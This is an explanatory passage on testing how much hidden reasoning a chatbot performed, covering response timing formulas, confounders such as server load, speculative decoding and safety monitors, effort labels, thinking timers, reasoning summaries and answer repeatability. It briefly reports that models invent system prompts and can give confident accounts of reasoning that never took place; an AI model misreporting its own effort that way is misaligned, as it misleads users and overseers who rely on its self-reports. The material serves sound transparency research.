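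With this calibration, the attack identified the right category 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The prompts contained examples that widened the difference in length between the categories, so this figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. When Zhang and colleagues used exact token counts instead of times, the attack on GPT-4o identified the right category 86.9 per cent of the time on five such tasks. Timing therefore recovered much, but not all, of the information in the token count.

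The main problem was that the speed of OpenAI's servers varied. On the researchers' own machine, the time a model took and the number of tokens it generated had a correlation of at least 0.987. For GPT-4o the correlation was 0.370, so a straight line through the data would explain only about 14 per cent of the variation. The internet connection seems to have been a minor problem. In a separate test with a computer in Ohio and a rented server in Oregon that handled one request at a time, timing identified the language of a translation about as reliably as exact token counts did. On OpenAI's service, the time per token varied more than twofold even without the extreme outliers, while the network delay varied by about 30 per cent.

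The worked example's wide range of 50 to 150 tokens per second was justified, at least for a service that behaves as OpenAI's did in 2024. Calibrating at the time of the test also helps. Over five days, calibration alongside the attack did best on average and was more stable than using a speed averaged over a longer period. Its clearest advantage, about 6 per cent, came on the fifth day.

GPT-4o does not write hidden reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues were estimating the length of an ordinary answer. Their eavesdropper also had to choose between only two categories, which is easier than estimating a token count.

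### Timing hidden reasoning itself

The cryptographer Matthew Green applied the idea to reasoning models in May 2026. For *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, he had the model do either a simple computation or a very long one (a checksum), while the visible answer looked the same in both cases. He ran 80 trials, half of each kind, and measured on his own computer how long the model took before it responded. The waiting times gave a signal very similar to the one in the programming interface's record of how much the model had reasoned.

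The visible answers matched, so their length can't explain the difference in time. This makes the comparison a more direct test of the formula's central idea than the GPT-4o experiment. It is also an easier test to pass, because the task, which Green calls absurd, was designed to make one kind of reasoning far longer than the other. The post charts the times but doesn't give an error rate or convert the times into tokens. The results support the claim that a large difference in hidden reasoning produces a visible difference in waiting time, but they don't establish how small a difference a tester could detect.

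Green expects the signal to be detectable in most products that offer only a chat window, but did not try the public versions of ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce the report, and Green then sent the scripts too late. The report also covered a second, unrelated finding, and Green's account does not make clear which part OpenAI tried or how, which weakens OpenAI's reply as evidence against the timing result. Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications, which does not dispute that the leak exists.

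There is good reason to think Green is right about chat windows. A service could hide the signal by delaying quick answers to match slow ones, but Zhang and colleagues calculated that doing this for translation would add 93 per cent to one model's average response time, even though its slowest language needed only about twice as many tokens as the others. GPT-6 Astra's waits range from 3 seconds to more than 200, and few users would accept a three-minute delay on every simple question.

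## What else makes an answer slow or fast, and how can a test allow for it?

The timing formula, R = v × (W − D), gives the wrong number of reasoning tokens if anything besides reasoning lengthens the silent wait W, or if the fixed delay D or the generation speed v has changed since the tester measured it. The table lists the main causes, assuming the tester measured D and v at a quiet time, with a short prompt and no tools.

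| Cause | What it does | Estimate of R |
|---|---|---|
| Busy servers | Raise D and lower v | Too high |
| Long prompt | Raises D | Too high |
| Cached prompt | Lowers D | Too low |
| Speculative decoding | Makes v differ between reasoning and answer | Either |
| Faster paid tier | Raises v | Too low |
| Web search and other tools | Add time to W | Too high |
| Safety checks | May add time to W | Too high |
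| Bunched display | Lengthens W and makes v look faster | Too high |
| Opening filler text | Shortens W | Too low |
| Parallel reasoning | Adds tokens without adding to W | Too low |
| Different model | Changes D and v | Either |

### Busy servers

When a service is busy, requests queue for longer, which adds to D, and more of them share the hardware, which lowers v.

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured both effects by sending bursts of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor. With 8 requests in a burst, the first token came after 1.95 seconds on average, and the model then generated each answer at 35.8 tokens per second. With 56 requests, the first token took 9.33 seconds and the speed fell to 17.4 tokens per second. The outputs were about the same length, at 1,359 and 1,430 tokens. Nearly all of these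 tokens were reasoning, since the model needed only seven tokens to answer without reasoning.

A tester who calibrated during the small bursts and then timed a reply during a large one would have waited about 86.7 seconds. The formula would have given 35.8 × (86.7 − 1.95), or about 3,030 tokens, more than twice the real number. With the up-to-date speed and the old delay, it would have given about 1,470, only 3 per cent too high. For long waits, then, the tester mainly needs to remeasure the speed.

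Commercial services vary by more than this. For *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, researchers called several of them every hour for five days in July 2025, with the same questions and output length each time. The response time of Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, ranged from 6.5 to 450 seconds. The standard deviation of response times was about 4 per cent of the mean for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37 per cent for GPT-4o and 135 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. That last figure was measured from a computer in Wisconsin, and it was 43 per cent from one in South Carolina. A tester therefore has to measure the variation on the service and connection used for the test, rather than rely on somebody else's results.

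### Prompt length and caching

A long document raises D because the model has to read it, but caching can lower D. The service stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that developers' caches now last at least 30 minutes and that reusing them reduces latency.

If a chat service also caches text it has already read, the calibration can be wrong for long documents. The response time for the trivial prompt with the document attached includes the time to read it, but the time for the test prompt a minute later may not. By Epoch AI's measurements, reading 100,000 tokens takes up to about 2 seconds, so at 80 tokens per second the estimate could be 160 tokens too low. The tester can send the document once beforehand and discard that run, so that any caching affects the later runs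 equally. With short questions the effect is too small to matter.

### Speculative decoding

A model's speed can also depend on what it is writing. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model accepts a drafted token if its own probability for that token, p, is at least as high as the small model's probability, q. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability p/q, and supplies a replacement if it rejects it (Sandler, Üstün and colleagues, 2025, *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*). Every possible text is as likely under this rule as if the large model had written alone, so drafting affects speed but not quality.

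If the small model drafts γ tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with probability α, one check yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens.

With four drafted tokens, the model produces about 3.4 tokens per check when α is 0.8 and 2.3 when α is 0.6. The same model on the same hardware would write the more predictable text about 46 per cent faster.

Acceptance rates vary in practice. On school mathematics problems in several languages, Sandler and colleagues found a 13 per cent gap in acceptance rates between the fastest language and the slowest, Japanese. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested the technique on a widely used serving system and found that the number of accepted tokens varied markedly between requests, datasets and even positions in the same output. Testers should probably assume that commercial services use speculative decoding.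 *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that an acceptance rate of 80 per cent raises output by 66 per cent for one large model and doubles it for a larger one, so a provider without the technique would find it hard to compete.

The tester measures v on the visible answer, so the estimate is wrong if the hidden reasoning ran at a different speed. In *Directly Maximizing On-policy Expected Accepted Length for Speculative Decoding* (2026), every drafting method tested on two Qwen3 models gave a larger speed-up with thinking on than with thinking off. This may be because reasoning text is easier to predict. If so, the hidden reasoning runs faster than the visible answer, and the tester's estimate is too low. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment compared whole replies in the two modes and did not time the reasoning and the answer separately within one reply.

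A newer method could produce the opposite error, making the tester's estimate too high. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes drafting the answer while the model is still reasoning, so the finished answer can appear faster than the model wrote the reasoning. The size of any such error may also change with the load on the service. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that some drafting methods lose their advantage as more requests share the hardware, and can become slower than ordinary generation.

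### Faster paid tiers

Customers can pay for more speed from the same model. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the model then generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, but the option is not meant to shorten the time to the first token. In the formula, v rises and D stays about the same. The silent wait still gets shorter, because the model also generates its hidden reasoning faster. At 200 tokens per second, 2,280 reasoning tokens take 11.4 seconds, and a tester who assumed 80 tokens per second would estimate only 912.

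The speed can also change from one request to the next. If a customer's use of the fast tier grows too quickly, OpenAI may send the additional requests to standard processing.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that generates up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. At that rate, the chatbot could have generated almost 1,900 reasoning tokens before its four-second answer about the medicines, even with a fixed delay of 1.5 seconds. It almost certainly ran more slowly, because OpenAI launched the mode only for selected business customers of its programming interface.

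### Searches and safety checks

A web search adds time during which the model may generate nothing. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* examined a system in which fetching and processing a page took a median of about 6 seconds, and web access accounted for up to 53.7 per cent of the running time. At 80 tokens per second, the formula would wrongly count one six-second fetch as 480 reasoning tokens. Testers should switch off search and other tools where they can, and exclude any reply that cites web pages or shows other signs of a search.

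Safety checks are harder to exclude. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes real-time checks and an additional monitor that uses its own reasoning to review the conversation for potential harm. OpenAI does not say whether the answer has to wait for this monitor. If it does, a dangerous question may take longer than a harmless one even when the chatbot reasons equally hard about both, and a tester could mistake the delay for extra reasoning by the chatbot.

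### What appears on the screen

When text appears depends on the app as well as the model. The tianpan.co post *Where You Defined 'First Token' Decided Whether Your Latency SLO Was Real* describes a software team that switched to a reasoning model. The team's dashboard then showed first tokens arriving within 612 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, while users complained that the assistant had frozen. The dashboard was timing the first hidden reasoning token, and users were waiting another four to seven seconds for visible text.

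The same post estimates that passing text through the app and drawing it on the screen usually takes 50 to 300 milliseconds. Calibrating in the same app includes this delay in D. An opening phrase such as "Let me think about this" causes a larger error if it appears before the reasoning, because a tester who stops the clock there misses most of the wait. The tester should stop the clock at the first word of the actual answer and note when any filler appeared.

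Bunched display can distort both the measured wait and the measured speed. Suppose an 800-token answer takes ten seconds to generate, but the app holds back the first two seconds of text and shows it as a block. The silent wait is then two seconds too long, and the answer seems to take only eight seconds, a speed of 100 tokens per second instead of 80. In the worked example with the 30-second wait, the estimate would rise from 2,280 tokens to 3,050. Leaving the first block out of the word count corrects the speed and lowers the estimate to 2,440.

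### Parallel reasoning

Some systems reason in several streams at once, so response time doesn't capture all of their reasoning. GPT-5.6 has an Ultra setting that, according to Raschka, uses about the same effort level as Max but speeds up the work with four subagents, which are additional instances of the model. A primary agent divides the task among the subagents, which work at the same time, and then combines their results.

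When subagents work in parallel, the user waits only for the primary agent and the slowest subagent. Suppose every agent runs at the same speed. The primary agent writes 500 tokens of planning, four subagents write 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the primary agent writes another 1,000 before it answers. The system generates 13,000 tokens, but the user waits for only 500 + 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,500 of them. Someone who measured the wait and the speed perfectly would still miss more than half of the reasoning.

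OpenAI's figures for Ultra count only the primary agent's time but include the tokens from all the agents. On a test of searching for obscure facts, Ultra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 90.4 to 92.2 per cent, and OpenAI's charts, which use times estimated from simulations, show additional agents reaching better results in less time. OpenAI recommends this approach for complex work that divides cleanly into independent parts, so a question that has to be solved step by step should benefit less.

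When Ultra launched in July 2026, it was available on certain paid plans in ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex. A tester who uses such a setting can report the estimate only as a minimum and shouldn't compare it with an estimate for a single agent.

### What timing reveals about the model

If a service switches to another model without changing the label, D and v may both change. Timing carries so much information about a model that researchers have used it to estimate a model's size. For NightVision, a method published in July 2026, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, sent models very long prompts and asked for minimal output, so that reading the prompt took up most of the time. They modelled this time as

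T ≈ a + b × L × ℓ² × d,

where L is the model's number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt and d is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. They found a and b by timing models of known size. For an unknown model, they estimated d from the token probabilities that some programming interfaces report, solved the equation for L, and used d and L to estimate the total number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model.

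For models with at least three billion parameters, NightVision's estimates of the number of layers and the number of parameters were each off by about 53 per cent on average when the width was accurate. When NightVision also had to estimate the width, the error for the parameters rose to about 65 per cent. For smaller models, the errors were often over 100 per cent. The researchers tested open models on equipment they had calibrated, and a chat user doesn't have the token probabilities, so NightVision can't identify the model behind a chat window. Its results still show that the wait depends on the model even when there is no reasoning.

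However, speed alone is a poor way to identify a model. In the hourly tests described above, Llama-3.1-405B responded faster on one day in July 2025 than Llama-3.1-70B, which is less than a fifth of its size. The same model's speed can also vary widely between providers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, calculated that choosing among the providers of one DeepSeek model could raise its average speed by about 90 per cent over the official service.

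If a chatbot takes longer this week than last week, the tester should check whether its speed on a simple, fixed question has also changed. A longer wait at an unchanged speed suggests more reasoning. If the speed has changed too, the cause could be a different model or a busier service, and the tester can't tell which from timing. The tester also wouldn't notice a switch to a model that runs at the same speed.

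### Designing the test

A good test compares two prompts under conditions as similar as possible. The tester with the medicines might suspect that the chatbot skips reasoning when both drugs are well known. They could pair the original question with one about two rarely prescribed drugs, keeping the rest of the wording, the length and the requested answer format the same.

Each run should start in a fresh conversation, with memory off, because earlier messages lengthen the prompt and can change how much the model reasons. The tester sends the two prompts of a pair back to back and tosses a coin for the order. Barazandeh and colleagues did this when they compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without thinking. In another comparison, they collected the medium-effort answers about 13 hours after the low-effort ones, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of effort from changes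 at the provider.

Before and after each pair, the tester sends a reference prompt, a fixed question that shows how fast the service is running. A request for a plain 500-word description of a bicycle would work, and each run gives fresh values of D and v. If the two reference runs differ greatly, the service changed during the pair, and the tester can repeat the pair under a rule chosen in advance.

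A tester should spread the pairs over several times of day and both weekdays and weekends, because results from one time slot might not hold at others. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in its average score. They suspect that providers cut back on computation when demand is high, but they measured neither demand nor response times.

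Random order evens out delays that affect the two prompts by chance, such as a queue, but not delays that a prompt itself causes. If the question about rare drugs triggers a web search or a safety check every time, a thousand randomised pairs will show the same misleading difference. The tester can reduce this risk by matching the prompts closely, but if one question is dangerous and the other harmless, a critic can always object that a filter caused the delay.

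### Slow replies and timeouts

Medians keep a few very slow replies from dominating the result, as they do in the calibration. Logarithms also reduce the influence of extreme values, and they turn ratios into differences, which suits a comparison of how many times longer one wait is than another. For each pair, the tester calculates

ln(W_A − D) − ln(W_B − D).

For the earlier waits of 30 and 12 seconds, this is about 1.0, the logarithm of their 2.7-fold ratio after subtracting D. The tester then takes the median or mean of the logarithms for all the pairs and converts it back into a ratio. If some waits are so close to D that subtracting it leaves nothing, the tester can use the raw waits, but this will make the ratio look closer to 1 than it is.

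The tester also has to decide before the test how long to wait for a reply and what to do when none arrives. Deleting the timeouts would be a mistake, because the slowest replies are likely to contain the most reasoning. In Barazandeh and colleagues' results, 96 per cent of the answers that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave within 2.1 seconds in thinking mode had used no reasoning tokens, while the later answers had used a median of 225. A tester who kept only the fast answers would have concluded that the model hardly ever reasoned.

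A sensible rule is to record a timeout as "longer than ten minutes", or whatever the limit was, and count it among the longest waits. The median for a prompt is then still correct if fewer than half of its runs time out. Testers also need rules for error messages, refusals and the number of runs, because if they keep adding runs until a difference appears, they will eventually find one by chance.

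### How many runs?

The required number of runs depends on how much the times vary and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. For two prompts run separately, the usual approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln r)²,

where n is the number of runs of each prompt, σ is the standard deviation of the log times and r is the ratio to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size r if it exists.

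Suppose σ is 0.5, so about two thirds of the times fall between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical time. To detect a 1.5-fold difference, the tester needs about 24 runs of each prompt. Detecting a 1.2-fold difference takes about 118 runs of each, or 236 messages in total. That many messages could exceed a chat service's usage limit, and the service might then switch to another model partway through the test.

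The true σ may be higher or lower than 0.5. If response times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a few very large values, the hourly tests of GPT-4o imply a σ of about 0.36 and those of Llama-3.1-70B about 1.0. At 1.0, all the required numbers quadruple. Those tests also fixed the output length, but the amount of hidden reasoning can change between runs and add to the variation. About ten trial runs of each prompt will give a rough σ for planning the real test.

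Pairing prompts can reduce the number of runs needed. If slow periods affect both prompts in a pair, so that their log times have a correlation of 0.5, about 12 pairs are enough to detect a 1.5-fold difference. Pairing won't help much if most of the variation comes from the model reasoning for longer on some runs than on others.

*Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) reports a small test from October 2026 in which a mid-tier model did two tasks, three times each at low, medium and high effort. The tasks were a program with eight planted faults and a set of ten mathematics and counting problems. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the program and about a third longer on the problems. All 18 runs got full marks.

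With three runs per level and a σ of 0.5, a test can reliably detect only differences of roughly threefold or more. Detecting an increase of a third would take about 47 runs per level. Saxton doesn't report how much the times varied between runs, but three runs could have been enough for the programming task if σ was below about 0.18. Times increased on both tasks, as expected, but the sizes of the increases are very uncertain, and Saxton presents the result as an example of what can happen. Higher effort couldn't have raised the scores, because the model had already solved everything at the low setting.

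## What do thinking timers, reasoning summaries and effort labels show?

A chat window may display information about the model's reasoning. The menu has an effort label such as "High", a line above the reply may read "Thought for 20 seconds", and clicking that line may open a short summary of the reasoning. The label records only the effort requested, not how much reasoning the model did, and it is often unclear what the timer and the summary include.

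### The menus in late 2026

In late November 2026, paying ChatGPT users set the amount of thinking with a slider. OpenAI described the Medium level as "Standard thinking" and High as "Extended thinking", with Instant below them and Extra High above. Plus subscribers could go up to High, while the more expensive Pro plan also included Extra High and a separate option called Pro, which ran on a different model. Free users had only a "Think" button for harder questions. OpenAI did not give a number of tokens or seconds for any of these levels.

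Claude had a similar menu at about the same time. According to Anthropic, users click the model's name next to the send button and open "Effort", where some models also have a switch for thinking. Models that always think don't have the switch, and Anthropic advises choosing a lower effort level to make them think less. Developers can't fully disable thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5 either, because trying to do so returns an error. They can limit thinking to the gaps between tool calls, which should mean no thinking on a question that needs no tools.

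### How ChatGPT's labels changed

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, the company added a toggle for thinking time on 17 September 2025. BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason* reports that Plus and Business users could choose between Standard and Extended, and that Pro users also got Light and Heavy. Standard became the default for everyone. Plus users had previously had the Extended amount, so those who ignored the toggle got less thinking than before. The choice applied only on the web at first, so the same account could behave differently on a phone.

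News reports gave the internal effort values, which OpenAI calls "juice", behind these labels. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rolls out toggle for GPT-5 thinking effort levels* (2025) listed 18 for Standard and 64 for Extended, and Windows Report's *You can now choose how hard GPT-5 can "think" in ChatGPT* added 5 for Light and 200 for Heavy. These values show the order of the levels and suggest large gaps between them, but because they are settings, they don't show that Heavy produced 11 times as many reasoning tokens as Standard.

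OpenAI has changed the controls many times since then.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | Toggle with Standard and Extended, plus Light and Heavy for Pro users |
| 10 January 2026 | Less thinking at Standard and Light, and by mistake at Extended |
| 3 February 2026 | Slightly less thinking at Standard again |
| 4 February 2026 | Extended returns to its earlier level |
| 17 March 2026 | Menu shrinks to Instant, Thinking and Pro, with effort under "Configure" |
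| 28 April 2026 | Effort levels move into the model menu on the web |
| 10 June 2026 | Standard becomes Medium, Extended becomes High, Heavy becomes Extra High, and Light disappears |
| 6 August 2026 | Slider arrives with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol takes over the levels from Instant to Extra High |
| Late November 2026 | GPT-6.2 takes over the same levels |

The changes in January and February 2026 are the most awkward for a tester because the labels stayed the same while the amount of thinking fell. OpenAI said in its *Model Release Notes* that it had reduced thinking at the Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster replies. It had also reduced thinking at the Extended setting by mistake, for 25 days. A tester who compared Extended replies from December and late January might have found shorter waits and blamed the wording of the prompts. OpenAI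 did not publish the size of these reductions, so nobody can correct old results for them.

A label can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. Users who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 at the same thinking level when it arrived in October, and in late November "Latest" began to mean GPT-6.2. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) described the new model as a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for chat. So "High" could refer to several models within four months. OpenAI warns that "thinking time is not directly comparable across different models", because it tunes each one separately.

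When *ChatGPT Models Explained*, by AI Toolbox, compared OpenAI's own pages on 28 October 2026, they were inconsistent about which model free users get. The help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna, while the release notes and the price list showed GPT-6 Luna. A free account could have been on either, depending on how far the rollout of the new model had progressed.

Some of the changes have made testing easier. Before August 2026, moving from Instant to Thinking could change the model as well as the effort. OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that the same model would power both for Plus and Pro users. Comparing Instant with High on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore mostly tests effort, whereas comparing High with Pro on GPT-6 also involves two different models, Sol and Astra. OpenAI also wanted the tone to stay consistent across the levels, so a reply's style is now a weaker clue to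 which level produced it.

Automatic routing can override the user's choice, and its rules change. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages to a reasoning model. The next month, it announced that GPT-5 Instant now handled signs of distress equally well, and that it would send such conversations there instead when the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning. The same distressed message could have received extended reasoning one week and a fast reply soon afterwards.

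An effort label is still worth recording because it shows what the user requested. It is most useful for keeping the requested effort constant within a session. A tester who wants others to repeat the test should also record the date, plan, device and selected model, since "High" alone could refer to many configurations.

### What does the timer count?

A line such as "Thought for 20 seconds" shows how long the model spent reasoning only if the timer starts and stops when the reasoning does. OpenAI's help page on thinking levels doesn't define the timer.

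A thinking timer might start when the user sends the message, and so include any time spent in a queue, or it might start only when the model begins to generate. It might keep running while the model waits for a web search or a program to finish. If a second model writes the on-screen summary, the timer might also run until that summary is ready. Without documentation from the provider, a tester should treat all of these as possible.

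Anand, in *How long can I make ChatGPT think?*, exported a personal ChatGPT history and used a small program to find the longest thinking times in it. The top three were 6 minutes 50 seconds, 6 minutes 21 seconds and 6 minutes 1 second, all with OpenAI's o3 model and from roughly the same conversation.

In that conversation, Anand uploaded two months of vehicle data and asked ChatGPT to unzip the file and look for surprising insights, check them against the data, and analyze what drives the maintenance schedule. ChatGPT has to run programs for such tasks, so some of those minutes may have gone into computation outside the model. The next longest time, 5 minutes 42 seconds, came from a question about which technologies had become too cheap to meter. That question involved no data file, so ChatGPT could have produced more reasoning tokens for it than for the three prompts that took longer.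 The times show how long ChatGPT worked before each reply, but they can't be used to rank the four replies by amount of reasoning.

A tester can check whether a timer includes the time that tools take. In a chat that can run code, they could ask the model to run a program that waits 20 seconds, then reply with one word, and repeat the request with a program that finishes at once. If the timer shows about 20 seconds more for the first program, it includes tool time. Testing whether it includes time spent in a queue is harder, because a busy service usually also generates text more slowly, which lengthens the thinking time even if the timer leaves out the queue. Any result applies only to that app at that time.

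### Timer and stopwatch

A tester might hope to confirm a stopwatch measurement with the timer. In the earlier worked example, a 30-second wait with a fixed delay of 1.5 seconds gave 2,280 reasoning tokens at 80 tokens per second. If the timer reads "Thought for 28 seconds", the same speed gives 2,240 tokens, which is within 2 per cent of the first estimate.

Both clocks covered nearly the same interval, so their agreement mainly confirms that the tester used the stopwatch correctly. It doesn't help establish how many tokens the model generated while reasoning. If the true speed was 50 tokens per second, both estimates are 60 per cent too high. If both clocks included a web search, both estimates count that time as reasoning.

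A difference between the stopwatch and the timer can be more useful. If the stopwatch shows 30 seconds and the timer shows 20, about 8.5 seconds remain unexplained after subtracting the fixed delay of about 1.5 seconds. That time may have gone to a search, a safety check or something else the timer excludes, so the tester should not convert it into tokens without further evidence.

The stopwatch and the timer may also disagree because the model is still reasoning when the answer starts, which OpenAI says can happen with GPT-6 in Chat. Earlier, GPT-5.4 Thinking could show a plan of its reasoning at the start so that users could correct its course. A timer might include reasoning after the first visible word, which the stopwatch leaves out, but a tester would have to check this.

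One advantage of the timer is that it may be preserved in a screenshot or an exported history. A tester can't time a reply that somebody received last month, but may still be able to read "Thought for 4 seconds" above it. Like a short wait, a short thinking time limits how much the model can have reasoned, provided the timer covered all the reasoning.

The app's display can also make stopwatch timings wrong, but it doesn't affect a recorded thinking time. Until August 2026, OpenAI's iPhone app slowly replayed completed answers when a user returned to a conversation, so a user who timed the replay could mistake it for the model writing the answer.

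### Missing summaries

A model may have reasoned even when no summary appears. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in freedom of expression cases. They used the programming interface, so they could compare the summaries with the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI billed.

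They tried three prompts. The basic one asked for an assessment and a decision, and the expert one added a lawyer's step-by-step method. The third had the model work out a method from the Court's official guide and then apply it.

| Prompt | Average reasoning tokens | Average answer tokens | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| Expert method | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| Court's guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

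The model reasoned a lot in all three settings. Raina and colleagues note that even the replies with empty summaries used thousands of reasoning tokens. They call the empty summaries a limit on what the provider discloses, not a sign that the model reasons little.

These results only weakly suggest that an empty summary means a shorter reasoning process. Empty summaries were rarer in the settings with more reasoning, but that comparison rests on three averages. The prompts also differed in content, and the setting with the Court's guide used a higher effort level, so something other than length may have determined whether a summary appeared.

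The rate of empty summaries determines how much a missing one can tell a tester. Suppose the tester with the medicines considers it equally likely that the chatbot reasoned and that it didn't, and that a reply without reasoning never has a summary. If half of the replies with reasoning also lack one, as with the basic prompt, a missing summary raises the probability of no reasoning from 50 to 67 per cent:

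0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67.

If only 7 per cent of replies with reasoning lack a summary, the same calculation gives 93 per cent. A chat user usually doesn't know which rate applies, and ChatGPT may show summaries more or less often than the programming interface returns them. Providers can also choose to hide reasoning, as Anthropic did in its programming tool Claude Code. A visible summary is more informative than a missing one, because the service must have had some reasoning to summarise.

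A quick reply with no summary may also come from "Fast answers", a feature OpenAI introduced in April 2026 that lets ChatGPT respond sooner to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. A question about two household medicines might well qualify. Testers who want to study the model's reasoning should turn the feature off in the personalisation settings.

### Does a longer summary mean more reasoning?

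The answer seems to depend on the provider. For *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, the AI company Nous Research gave many models the same simple factual questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles in 2025. It then compared the total number of visible characters in the reasoning text and answer with the number of tokens billed.

Open models, which show their full reasoning, displayed about 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, a normal length for a token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this baseline, at 2.8, which suggests that Anthropic showed most of the model's reasoning at the time.

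Gemini models showed about one character per billed token. Condensing cut the visible text to about a third of its full length, but the text still grew in proportion to the number of billed tokens. If two Gemini replies had equally long answers and one had a summary 1,500 characters longer, that reply probably used about 1,500 more reasoning tokens. A tester who mistook the summary for the full reasoning would have estimated only about 500 more.

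For OpenAI's models and the other Claude models, the ratio was only about 0.3. The visible summary also did not get longer as the reasoning grew. The summary for a reply with 10,000 reasoning tokens could be no longer than the summary for a reply with 3,000, so its length was almost no guide to the amount of reasoning.

These models are old, and providers may have changed how they write summaries. Nous Research also observed that the flat pattern seemed to apply only when the service delivered the whole reply at once. When the text arrived gradually, as it does in a chat window, the summary kept updating during the reasoning. The number of updates might be a better clue than the length of the finished summary. A tester would first have to compare that number with known token counts.

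Nous Research found the reported number of reasoning tokens unreliable for several models. For Claude models, the number sometimes reflected the length of the visible summary instead of the original reasoning. For other models, it sometimes exceeded the number of tokens in the whole output, though some of these cases may have a harmless explanation, since Google lists reasoning and output separately. Nous Research relied mainly on the total number of billed tokens. A tester who calibrates a method against an interface's reasoning count should at least check that the count is consistent with that total.

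### Asking the model how hard it thought

The tester could also ask the chatbot whether it had thought carefully about the two medicines. The chatbot might reply that it had considered how the body processes each drug and then double-checked the result. Such a reply is weak evidence of careful thought, even though it is specific.

The model writes that reply like any other text, by continuing the conversation. It has no built-in clock or token counter. Unless the service puts the time or token count into the prompt, the model has to infer its effort from the text still available to it, which may no longer include the hidden reasoning. After a difficult question and a long, careful answer, "I thought about this at length" is a plausible continuation, whether or not it is true.

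Models can also describe hidden text that doesn't exist. Matthew Green, who timed hidden reasoning in the experiment described earlier, found that models invented system prompts (standing instructions from a provider or developer) that they did not have. If a model can invent convincing instructions, it can presumably also invent a convincing account of reasoning that never took place.

A correct reply may not add anything either. Anthropic writes the effort setting into Claude's prompt, so Claude could answer "high" just by repeating the label the tester has already read. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask, but that statement doesn't cover how much the model reasoned about a particular question.

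Testers can check how much a model's account of its own effort depends on the wording of the question. They make two copies of a conversation after the same reply, then ask the model in one why it answered so quickly and in the other why it took so long. If it accepts both premises and explains each, the wording is shaping its account. With developer access, a tester could also ask the model after each of several dozen replies to estimate how many reasoning tokens it used, then compare the estimates with the reported counts.

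## Does giving the same answer every time show that the model thought harder?

Suppose the tester asks about the two medicines in five fresh conversations, and each time the chatbot wrongly says they are safe together. The repeated answer is good evidence that the mistake is not a fluke. But it is poor evidence of how the mistake came about, because a model that recalls a false fact without any reasoning could be just as consistent as one that worked the question out.

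### Measuring repeatability

The simplest measure of repeatability is the share of new conversations in which a chatbot gives its most common answer to the same question. If it calls two drugs safe in 70 per cent of conversations, unsafe in 20 per cent and declines to say in 10 per cent, that share is 0.7.

Another measure is the chance that two runs agree. They can agree by both saying "safe", both saying "unsafe" or both declining, so the chance is the sum of the squared probabilities:

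A = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

This measure also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. If the other 30 per cent of conversations all ended in "unsafe", A would be 0.58, although the most common answer would still make up 70 per cent.

A tester has to estimate these numbers from a limited set of runs. Suppose that in ten runs the model answers "safe" seven times, answers "unsafe" twice and refuses once. The runs form 45 pairs, of which 21 match on "safe" and one matches on "unsafe", so the estimate of A is 22/45, or 0.49. Squaring the observed shares and adding them would give 0.54, which is slightly too high because it counts every run as agreeing with itself.

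The tester also has to decide in advance which replies count as the same answer. Two replies hardly ever match word for word, and broad categories produce more agreement than narrow ones. "Safe" and "safe at normal doses" could count as one answer or two, depending on how broad the categories are.

### What five matching answers can establish

If an answer has probability p, the chance that n runs all give it is pⁿ. With p = 0.9, five runs all give that answer 59 per cent of the time. With p = 0.7, they do so 17 per cent of the time. A tester who sees five identical answers therefore can't rule out that the chatbot gives a different answer in three conversations out of ten.

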